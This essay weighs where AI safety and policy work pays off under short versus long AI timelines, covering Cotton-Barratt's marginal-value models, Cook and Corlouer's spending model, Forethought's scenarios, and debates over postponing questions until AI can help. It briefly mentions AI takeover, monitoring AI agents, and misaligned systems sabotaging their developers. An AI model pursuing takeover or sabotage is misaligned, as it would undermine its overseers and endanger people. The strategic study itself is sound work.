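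1 / (*z* ln(*y*/*x*)).

One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 researcher-years, and a tenth of that when the total is 1,000. The marginal value of work is therefore proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* includes all the work people do before they need the answer, including future work. Cotton-Barratt later applied similar reasoning to whole research fields.

The 2015 paper treats AI within 20 years as early and AI 20 to 70 years away as late. It leaves out the possibility that AI takes longer still. Let *p* be the probability of each case, *n* the relevance of work done today to the problem people would then face, and *r* the total effort they will have devoted to it by then. With S for soon and L for later, the value of extra work for early AI relative to late AI is

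*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

The last ratio is upside down because marginal value falls as total effort rises. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate the inputs.

| Input | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early relative to late | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early relative to late | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
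| Total effort, late relative to early | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Effort so far, late relative to early | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI would be about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though late AI seemed four to five times as likely.

### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later, which Cotton-Barratt didn't believe. His second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. Raising the total done so far by 1% then raises the total at every later date by 1%.

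Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in total work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the comparison does not depend on the arrival date. One researcher-year is a larger percentage of a small body of past work than of a large one, so its value is proportional to the probability of the case divided by the effort so far. Using the medians, the value of work on early AI relative to work on late AI is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

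Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two models. A memo for a particular vote is closer to the first, and a paper that opens a new field is closer to the second. He also concluded that work aimed at scenarios where AI arrives late should mainly try to attract more people, since most of its value comes from doing so.

Neither result is precise. The first model gives 0.12 when we combine the estimates least favourable to work on early AI, and 153 when we combine the most favourable. The second ranges from 0.17 to 17. Perhaps nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. The models are more useful for finding which input a disagreement depends on.

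### The first model with present-day assumptions

More than half of Cotton-Barratt's early period, 2015 to 2035, has already passed, so a present-day version needs a new dividing line. Here, AI within five years counts as early and anything after that as late. Ord's one-in-five chance for the next five years gives an early-to-late probability ratio of 0.25. An alternative is even odds, which roughly fits the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to the March 2026 essay, he had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

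We can keep the old median of 1.5 for relevance. For total effort, we assume that early AI arrives after 2.5 years on average and late AI after 15. If the total work ever done grows at a constant annual rate *g*, it will be (1 + *g*)^12.5 times as large by the later date. These assumptions are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Annual growth in total effort | Total effort, late relative to early | Value of early work, Ord's odds (0.25) | Value of early work, even odds (1) |
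|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 25% | 16 | 6.1 | 24 |

Given Ord's odds, a change in how fast total effort grows would most easily reverse the answer. Work aimed at early AI is more valuable only if total effort grows by more than about 8% a year. Growth would stay above that threshold if it continued at its past rate of 10% to 25%, though only slightly at the lower end. But funding could run out, or governments could start spending heavily after another incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

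With 20% growth, work on late AI is more valuable than work on early AI only for someone who puts the chance of AI within five years below about 6%. Two people who disagree about timelines could therefore agree on which work to prioritize, provided they expect the field to keep growing quickly.

The answer also depends heavily on diminishing returns. If every hour of work were equally useful, however much others had done, the effort ratio would disappear from the formula. With Ord's odds, the result would be 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.4, at any rate of growth. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a garden, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Some of the work of getting analysis used is similar, since briefing a hundred legislators takes about ten times as many meetings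 as briefing ten.

Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* argues that this happens when some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, because only a limited amount is left to gain after the best ones. Early work would then be even more valuable relative to late work. Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions could change substantially under a different curve, and that the logarithmic curve fails when people know something definite about a problem's difficulty. For example, if a slow method would certainly work after 100,000 hours, the chance of success jumps at that point.

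Neither of his models includes lead time. If early AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 60 months, a project with a lead time of *L* months has a 1 − *L*/60 chance of being in time, and we have to multiply the value of early work by that chance. Any project of up to five years would be in time for late AI.

With Ord's odds and 20% growth, an 18-month study is about 2.6 times as valuable if it is aimed at early AI rather than late AI. The two aims are equally valuable at a lead time of about 44 months, and longer projects should aim at late AI. With 10% growth, they are equally valuable at about 11 months. A slow-growing field should therefore aim only its quickest work at early AI, although it has fewer people to do the rest.

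The calculation compares only the chance of solving the problem in each case. It leaves out how good the future would be if people succeeded, which Forethought thinks differs between timelines.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Funders have a similar choice between spending now and saving. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (October 2022), Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate how much funders should spend each year. They concluded that the best rate for the current decade was usually between 5% and 35% of available capital. They estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were then spending at most 3%.

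The model has a single funder who controls all the money. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and the rest earns a return. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence means control over how developers build AGI, whether through personal connections or laws.

Spending more in a single year brings steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year, and doubling the budget for influence produces 15% more influence, so a funder who saves everything for one large burst gets poor value. Influence fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and it becomes more expensive as competitors try to sway the same developers. Research goes out of date more slowly, at about 3% a year.

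The model combines research and influence into a measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: it rises slowly when preparedness is low, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. The funder's aim is to maximise

the sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives in that year) × (chance of success, given preparedness by then) × (discount).

The discount of 2% a year allows for other catastrophes that could make the work useless before AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer solved the equations numerically for three levels of difficulty and three median AGI arrival dates.

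The highest spending rate, about 35% a year, was for a hard problem with a median arrival date of 2030. For an equally hard problem with a median of 2050, the rate was about 5%. The S-shaped curve partly explains this pattern, because funders on its flat lower part may do better to save until they have enough money to reach the steep part. With medium difficulty and a median of 2040, the best schedule averaged about 12% a year and did about 15% better than spending a constant 4%.

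Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of a "fire alarm", a recognised warning shortly before AGI. With six months' warning, during which the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money, their measure of success was 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% higher. These gains are relative, so six months' warning would raise a measure of 0.30 to about 0.41. Starting with 50% more money raised the measure by only 22%.

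The two warning cases differ in both time and money, so we can't isolate the effect of the extra six months. The warning also made it better to spend *more* beforehand, likely in part because Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would buy little new research during the warning, while existing research would make further progress easier. This fits the cases in which officials used proposals that were already written. However, the result depends on people recognising the warning, and the model has no false alarms.

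Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it doesn't explicitly include research the funder hasn't paid for, such as work in universities. If outsiders will do a lot of research anyway, the funder's schedule matters much less, especially over long timelines. The model also treats the arrival date of AGI as fixed, so influence can't delay it.

The model also omits one purpose of strategic analysis, because it has a stock of research and a stock of influence but no way to learn which research or which kind of influence is worth funding. Early spending in the model suffers from the nearsightedness Ord described only in that research gradually becomes outdated. Accounting for nearsightedness fully would probably favour spending less on specific projects at first and more on finding out which of them to fund.

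The inputs are also rough. Users can set about 40 of them, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more" when making his own estimates. His estimate of the money available was soon out of date, because more than half of the wealth he based it on belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after the model appeared.

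At the end of that November, Cook added a simulation that replaced most of the single estimates with ranges and allowed the funder's capital to fall. In this simulation, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. He cautioned that he had run few samples, but even the lowest of these rates was above 3%, his and Corlouer's upper estimate of what funders were spending.

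## Whether to plan for short or long timelines

The years in which AI is most likely to arrive may not be the best ones to plan for. A timeline's priority depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is the expected effect of a given effort if that timeline is correct. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. She should plan for that case if a month of her work would achieve more than three times as much in it as it would if AI arrived later.

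Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people pay far more attention to probability than to leverage. Those who do discuss leverage have usually concluded that short timelines deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify.

### The case for acting as if time is short

Cotton-Barratt's first model gives extra weight to early AI because fewer people will have worked on it. Delaney adds that most of the world isn't taking an early intelligence explosion seriously, which gives unusual influence to the few who are. But many people in the field are junior, and they will have better jobs and contacts if AI arrives later. Under the logarithmic returns Cotton-Barratt assumed, a person whose influence grows as fast as the field's total effort would contribute about as much whether AI arrives early or late. The argument for focusing on early AI is therefore strongest for people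 who already have most of the influence they will ever have.

An AI takeover also seems more likely if AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to remove. Delaney says that for somebody who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from unusually early AI. The typical catastrophe might then happen at the 20th percentile of that person's timeline, the date by which they think AI has a 20% chance of having arrived.

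Higher risk increases leverage only up to a point, however. One common model assumes that each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A little extra effort then raises the chance of success, *p*, by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 0.09 when the risk of failure is 10%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and about 0.05 when it is 95%. Compared with a 10% risk, the same work achieves nearly three times as much at 50%, but only about half as much at 95%. Someone who thinks early AI would almost certainly end in disaster therefore has a reason to plan for later dates, when they have a better chance of changing the outcome.

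Nearsightedness is also less of a problem with early AI, because we know more about who will build it. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a forum question from November 2020, Kokotajlo pointed out that some people worried about safety already worked on the projects likely to build it. If AI arrives later, a less sympathetic company or a government might build it. But knowing who will make a decision doesn't help if that person won't listen. Delaney suggests that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept advice on AI safety may do better to prepare for a later administration.

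Finally, it is easier to switch from planning for short timelines to planning for long ones than the reverse. A researcher who prepares for AI in 2028 has time to make another plan if it arrives later, but one who prepares for 2040 may have none if it arrives sooner. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and AI is equally likely to arrive in five or ten years. If it hasn't arrived after five years, all 100 will spend the next five preparing for the later date. To give both dates the same 500 researcher-years, the field has to spend all of the first five years on the earlier date.

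This calculation assumes that preparation for the later date is just as useful if it starts in year six, which is false for work with many steps that must happen in sequence. Delaney's example is building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. If an international agreement needs eight years of preparation, people have to start now, even though many more researcher-years will be available later.

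Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines slightly stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of transformative AI by the end of the current presidential term, so his 30th percentile would be early 2029, about a year before his median. Ord's would be between 2031 and 2038. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, because in theory people should weigh an action's effects across all timelines.

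### Forethought's three scenarios

In a January 2026 Forethought research note, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill dispute the claim that short timelines have more leverage. They compare three dates by which AI research might be fully automated.

In the 2027 scenario, better software drives most of the intelligence explosion, so progress is very fast and one company or government could gain a decisive lead. Governments hardly use AI, and the US government has made no major investment in safety research. People in AI safety are fairly rich from their investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money usefully in time.

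In the 2035 scenario, society has had nearly a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. The United States probably still leads, though China may have overtaken it, and other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leading developers. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so people may be able to use large numbers of human-level AI workers during the intelligence explosion.

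Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The value of each depends on success at the other:

value of reducing takeover risk = cut in the chance of takeover × value of a future without takeover

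value of improving the future = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover.

Most arguments for planning for short timelines consider only how much risk people could remove. But preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a dictator would then control the world. Taylor and MacAskill therefore each estimated how good the future would be in each scenario if AI did not take over. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that such a future requires four things to go well. Each percentage below applies only if everything in the rows above it has gone well.

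| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
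| Value of the future, as printed in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Power is extremely concentrated if fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Failures of reflection include fixing a society's values too early, and failures of bargaining include cases where groups with different values can't make deals that would benefit them all.

Taylor's figures imply that the 2035 future is 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one, and MacAskill's imply that it is 1.54 times as valuable. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario and by 1.4 points in the 2027 scenario. On Taylor's estimate, she would do about 9% more good in the 2027 scenario, because 1.4 is greater than 1.29. On MacAskill's, she would do about 10% more good in the 2035 scenario.

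These comparisons concern only leverage. If the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one, she should plan for 2035 on either estimate. To justify planning for 2027, she would have to cut the risk by about 2.6 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's.

Taylor's notes explain why the middle date has the lowest risk of concentration of power. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead, with a 22% chance that a coup follows, and China a 10% chance of a lead, with a 50% chance that extreme concentration follows. The total risk is about 24%, including 19 points from the United States. By 2045 the risk from the United States has fallen to about 2 points, but the risk from China has risen to 25. One reader asked why the United States should be expected to lose its lead. Forethought's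 main answer is that China may learn to make advanced chips, and that chip production will matter more in a later intelligence explosion.

The rows on values and reflection account for most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027. If we hold them constant, the 2035 future is only 4% more valuable on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Those two rows are also the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unconfident about reflection. Taylor's four figures for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14.

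Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their results. They initially expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, and had not appreciated how much China's growing influence would count against the longer ones. They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They consider the estimates less important than the general point that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what would happen afterwards.

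Their advice depends on what people can contribute. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start at once should probably prepare for short timelines if they are trying to prevent a takeover. Funders with the same aim should plan for something closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when nobody has time to start organisations or train staff. Money might also achieve more in a slower transition, when funders could pay for AI workers that do safety research.

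Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve a future without takeover plan for around 2045. The chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher on long timelines, so their improvements are more likely to matter. Researchers would also understand the problems better by then, though they might have lost their current access to the people who run AI projects, especially if a government had taken over the work. An analyst who studies how to keep control of AI systems could therefore have good reason to plan for a different decade than one who studies how to share power once people have it.

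### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published two months later, Ord argues that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of having short or long timelines, because well-informed experts still disagree. Someone confident in a narrow range has to assume that most other experts are wrong, even though those experts know things that no single person is in a position to judge.

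Many of those experts are very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this distribution would fairly conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. Ord's own interval, for transformative AI, runs from 3 to 100 years.

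Part of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Some of the surveys Ord uses also date from 2022 and 2023, and he wrote before METR's November report. But even a large shift towards earlier dates can leave a wide distribution. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, still gave a one-in-ten chance that AI would take more than about 25 years.

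Ord warns officials against two mistakes in responding to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear. By then, AI will probably already be changing the world, and only crude responses will be possible.

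He therefore wants governments and universities to hedge against early AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone further and are betting on early AI, though he admits he doesn't know how all of them spend their time.

A portfolio that also covers later dates would include founding research fields and organisations, doing foundational research, earning doctorates, training students, writing books and rising through a large institution. These take years to produce results but can have very large effects. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

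Ord puts the chance of AI within five years at one in five, so a five-year project has to be worth 1.25 times as much as a quick alternative to be the better choice. He thinks many projects meet this threshold, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. The threshold is higher when quick work is also more neglected. If neglect doubles the value of the quick alternative, the slow project has to be worth 2.5 times the alternative's original value.

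Another reason to start slow work, according to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, is that AI agents may later be able to finish it. One commenter cautions that someone would have to decide to assign the agents to it.

Planning for later dates also affects how an analyst should work. Nine years before Ord's essay there were no large language models, and by 2035 there could be different leading companies, double-digit unemployment from AI and a Chinese chip industry that American export controls helped create. Ord recommends being more open to policies that couldn't pass today, spending less time on daily AI news and being cautious about claims that will look foolish if AI arrives late. Many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, so its authors and others worried about AI may lose credibility if 2027 passes without the events it describes.

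### Readers who expect AI sooner

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and other experts' later estimates had not changed his view much. At those odds, a five-year project that would be useless after automation has to be worth twice as much as a quick alternative to justify choosing it.

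Greenblatt also expected work aimed at short timelines to be useful under long timelines more often than the reverse. For instance, a method for monitoring AI agents could help in 2028 or 2035. Another reader thought such work might do more than a little harm if powerful AI comes later. AI companies have used the belief that powerful AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves, and the reader thought this had made AI advance faster. The objection applies more to building AI than to analysis, but analysts can also contribute to a race by telling governments that one is already under way.

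A third reader disputed Ord's view that the field is hedging enough. This reader had seen almost no research that explained how to solve problems other than alignment (making AI do what people intend) in a short time. Whether it offers such an explanation is a useful test of strategic analysis. If a report on the fair distribution of AI's benefits recommends a new international body, it should also explain what could be done before that body exists.

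*Timelines to what?* responds to Ord by focusing on when the most important decisions will be made instead of when AI will arrive. In a conversation with the author, Greenblatt estimated that 15% of the total importance of those decisions falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These dates are noticeably later than his forecasts for AI, because people will still be making important decisions after AI research is automated.

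The post applies these figures to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. She would miss the decisions before 2029, worth 15 points, but gain 40% of the next 45, or 18 points, so the degree is barely worth taking.

The author then multiplies the importance of decisions before 2029 by three, because fewer people will be working on them, and divides the importance of those after 2036 by three. The shares, rescaled to total 100%, become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree now loses her 44 points and gains her 17, so she should start work immediately.

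The author admits that these multipliers may be completely wrong, since they come from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question. Much smaller multipliers would lead to the same conclusion, because any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 makes the degree a mistake. But the example also assumes that she would have as much influence in an entry-level job in 2027 as in the same career eight years later. If she would have only a third as much in her first two years, she would give up about 15 points of the weighted total by taking the degree, and it would again be worth taking.

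### Dividing the work

A field can prepare for several timelines at once by having people specialise. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. Policy inside AI companies can matter within months. American government policy matters on nearly all timelines, while Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more on longer ones.

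A reader of Delaney's post suggested a grid with possible actions in the rows, timelines in the columns and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. Actions that rate well in every column would suit people who are very unsure about timelines. In strategic analysis, these might include working out what outside evaluators need to see, since a company could use the answer next year and a government could use it in 2035.

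A single researcher has less reason to spread her effort, because the field as a whole can hedge. Her best choice depends on what others are doing. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, and that work on short timelines would be three times as valuable as work on long ones if both received the same total effort. The field should then devote three quarters of its effort to short timelines, counting the work people will do later. If it will devote 90%, one more researcher does three times as much good by working on long timelines. If it will devote 60%, she does twice as much good by working on short ones.

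Two people who agree about when AI will arrive and what is at stake can therefore be right to give her different advice if they disagree about how the field divides its time between short and long timelines. Ord suspects that the field neglects long timelines, while *Timelines to what?* suggests that the current split may be about right. Neither has a count, and Delaney recommends making one. Asking research groups which dates their current projects assume would be quicker than most strategic research, and it would show new researchers which work is scarce.

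## Postponing questions until AI can help answer them

A question that hardly anybody studies today may get far more attention once AI systems can do strategic analysis. Work on it now could therefore add almost nothing, even if the question looks neglected. People who reason this way favour deferring such questions, which they call "punting". A list of research questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, *crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations*, uses the word more broadly to include investing money for others to spend later. One question on the list is whether those people would act in ways we would endorse. The same doubt applies when we leave a decision to a future government or company with AI advisers.

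The pessimistic argument's fourth premise is that AI will not help in time. That premise is false for choices that people will make after AI has become good at strategy, so questions about those choices can wait. But waiting doesn't help with choices that come earlier, such as the conditions on automated AI research that companies are settling now, and questions about those remain just as urgent.

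### The case for postponing

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob set out the argument in *Which questions can't we punt?*. It has three premises.

1. There are more open strategic questions than researchers have time to study.
2. AI, along with more human attention, will at some point greatly increase the capacity to study them.
3. Research done before then will add very little to the answers that people can still work out afterwards.

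Therefore researchers should concentrate on what people need to know for the decisions that come before the increase.

The first premise is hard to dispute when the field has only dozens of dedicated researchers. But it is a reason to change topics only for people who can do the more urgent work about as well as their current work. A specialist in space law may contribute more by studying space law than by forecasting the AI industry, even if her work is worth much less because it could wait.

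The second premise is a forecast. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors say the early period of the AI transition ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce something. They guess this is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. At 100 times the capacity, five years of the field's present work would take 18 days if people and AI systems could do all of it in parallel, though steps that must be done in sequence would take longer.

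They also assume that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations usually come before big ones. People deciding what to do about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything) would then already have had help from weaker systems. If AI improved in one sudden jump, little of that help would arrive in time.

The third premise follows from the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt used in his 2015 models. If others later do 100 times as much work, a month of research today has about 1% of the value it would otherwise have. This doesn't apply to research that somebody uses before the increase, or to research that makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better. Waiting also reduces the nearsightedness that Ord described.

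The three authors don't want everyone to work this way, and accept that there is also a place for people who follow their curiosity or start from whatever will matter most in the end. They disagree more sharply with the view that strategy for the next few years is settled and only needs to be carried out, which is roughly the position of the 2026 essay on political will.

### What to keep and what to postpone

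Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors sort the questions worth studying now into five groups: how the early period will go, which dangers will arise during it, what position we should want to be in when it ends, how people can influence it, and which basic concepts we need. They would look somewhat past the early period, perhaps until the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can reason reliably from what happens after that back to what we should do today.

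For issues that arise later, they would assume that a question should wait unless there was a specific reason to study it now. They don't think a subject's being important and neglected is reason enough. The table shows how they would divide six areas of research.

| Area | Postpone | Study now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead on to later ones |
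| Alignment | Plans for superintelligence that appears in a world otherwise like ours | Risks from earlier systems, and how to make those systems trustworthy enough to help with harder problems |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Coups and other concentrations of power that could happen sooner |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, and some rough study of what may happen in the middle period |
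| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal instead of sabotaging its developers | Whether systems will be able to make deals before anyone wants to offer them |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to what systems report about themselves | Which systems may deserve moral concern, when they may exist, and which decisions will be hard to reverse |

Several entries on the right are questions about timing. These are nearly always worth working on early, because no one can safely postpone an issue without first estimating when it will arise. The paper also recommends a quick first answer even to questions that seem able to wait, in case that judgment is wrong.

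Their reason for studying basic concepts now is that AI may learn to do strategic research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. In that case, clearer concepts from humans would stay useful for longer and would improve the AI's work. One reader was sceptical because such work is slow and its quality is hard to judge. Both points can be true, and the difficulty of judging the work is also a reason to expect AI to struggle with it, since developers can more easily train systems on tasks whose results they can check.

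### Ord's objection

Ord replied that the argument would succeed if we could be certain which questions would get more than 100 times as much work before anyone needed the answers. We can't be. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of getting that much extra work in time, and a 50% chance of getting no appreciable extra work at all. Research done today is nearly worthless in the first case but keeps its full value in the second, so its expected value falls by about half. More generally, if later work will make today's work redundant with probability *p*, today's work keeps about

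1 − *p*

of its value. At a *p* of 90%, that is a tenth.

Losing half the value often doesn't justify changing topic. Ord pointed out that a person's projects vary so much in value that their best project on a late-stage question may well be more than twice as valuable as their best on an early one. He therefore thought timing should be an important factor in choosing what to work on, but shouldn't rule any topic out.

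The same arithmetic applies to the whole field. With logarithmic returns, each question should get effort in proportion to its importance multiplied by 1 − *p*. A late-stage question with a *p* of 50% should get half as much work as an equally important question that can't wait, and one with a *p* of 90% should get a tenth as much. These small shares can add up because so many strategic questions concern the later stages. If a field has five questions that can't wait and 30 equally important ones with a *p* of 90%, the 30 should together get three eighths of the effort, which is much more than a quick first answer to each would take.

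Ord also doubted that *p* is often above 90%, because AI's help could fail to arrive in several ways. The intelligence explosion might happen inside a laboratory that doesn't do this kind of research. Outsiders might lack access to the best systems. Decision makers might need the analysis earlier than expected, since they take time to get used to new ideas. Or AI might become very good at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. If these four failures were independent and each had a 5% chance, *p* would be 81%. For *p* to reach 90%, each chance would have to be below about 2.6%. If the failures tend to happen together, *p* could be somewhat higher.

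### Worlds in which the help does not come

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but not with treating the result as a simple discount. If late-stage work pays off only in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive in time, he argued, researchers should picture those worlds and ask how much anyone could change in them. Call the leverage in those worlds *L*, where *L* = 1 means that a month of work achieves as much there as it would on an equally important question that can't wait. The work then keeps

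(1 − *p*) × *L*

of its value, ignoring the small amount that survives when the help does arrive.

| Chance that later work makes today's redundant | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 250% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

At a *p* of 90%, fivefold leverage restores half the value, and tenfold leverage restores all of it. Cotton-Barratt thought worlds without timely help look significantly worse than worlds with it, but he was unsure which kind offers more leverage.

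The answer may depend on why AI help is unavailable. If AI is still poor at philosophy when a philosophical decision must be made, decision-makers may be eager for human analysis, and *L* could be well above 1. If help is unavailable because a single laboratory is racing ahead in secret, its leaders may not read outside research either, and *L* could be close to zero. A researcher who works on a late-stage question as insurance should therefore say which failure she is insuring against, and write for people who would still read her work if it happened. Ord agreed that this conditional reasoning was technically correct. He thought researchers could apply it fairly easily during a project, by imagining that no AI advice will be available when the issue arrives, but would find it harder to apply when choosing between projects.

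Cotton-Barratt added that people might also be able to influence whether the help comes in time. Suppose that timely AI analysis would raise the chance of handling some issue well from 30% to 60%. A project that makes timely help 2 percentage points more likely then raises the overall chance of success by 0.6 points. A study that would raise the chance of success by 5 points without AI help, but has only a one-in-ten chance of being relevant, raises it by 0.5 points. As this hypothetical example shows, a small increase in the chance of timely help can be worth as much as a good study of the issue itself.

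He also thought that *p* could safely exceed 90% for some questions. Some things people will eventually want to do are much harder than others, and by the time they can do the hardest, they will have been able to do the easier ones for a while. For example, someone before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Ord still held that only a few questions are like this, and he suspected that they were picturing different futures as the normal case. Cotton-Barratt expects useful AI advice by default and considers exceptions, while Ord gives more weight from the start to futures in which the advice comes late or goes to the wrong people.

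Estimating *p* separately for each question would help, because the milestone of 100 times today's capacity refers only to total capacity. AI could greatly increase that total through economic forecasting while adding little to work on the moral status of machines.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse on what cannot wait

Some people would postpone work on nearly everything except alignment. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other preparation will have mattered, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, more manual searching today will help only until the new methods arrive. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also identify several situations in which waiting fails.

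The simplest reason not to postpone a question is that the danger it concerns comes before the AI that could deal with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to be capable of helping a group of people seize a country before it could seize one by itself, because those people would start with money, followers or command of an army. If the attempt succeeded, nobody else could use a later, wiser system to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

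In other cases, the chance to prevent a danger comes long before the danger itself. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could influence whether they later build armies of drones. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives also hold office for years at a time, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may be people voters or boards chose well before it began.

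An agreement can also be easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning everything, the United States has an 80% chance, and the value of resources to each country rises with the square root of its share. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth 45% as much to China as having everything, compared with 20% for the gamble. A guaranteed 80% share is worth 89% as much to the United States, compared with 80% for the gamble. Both would gain by signing before the winner is known, but after that the winner would only lose by sharing.

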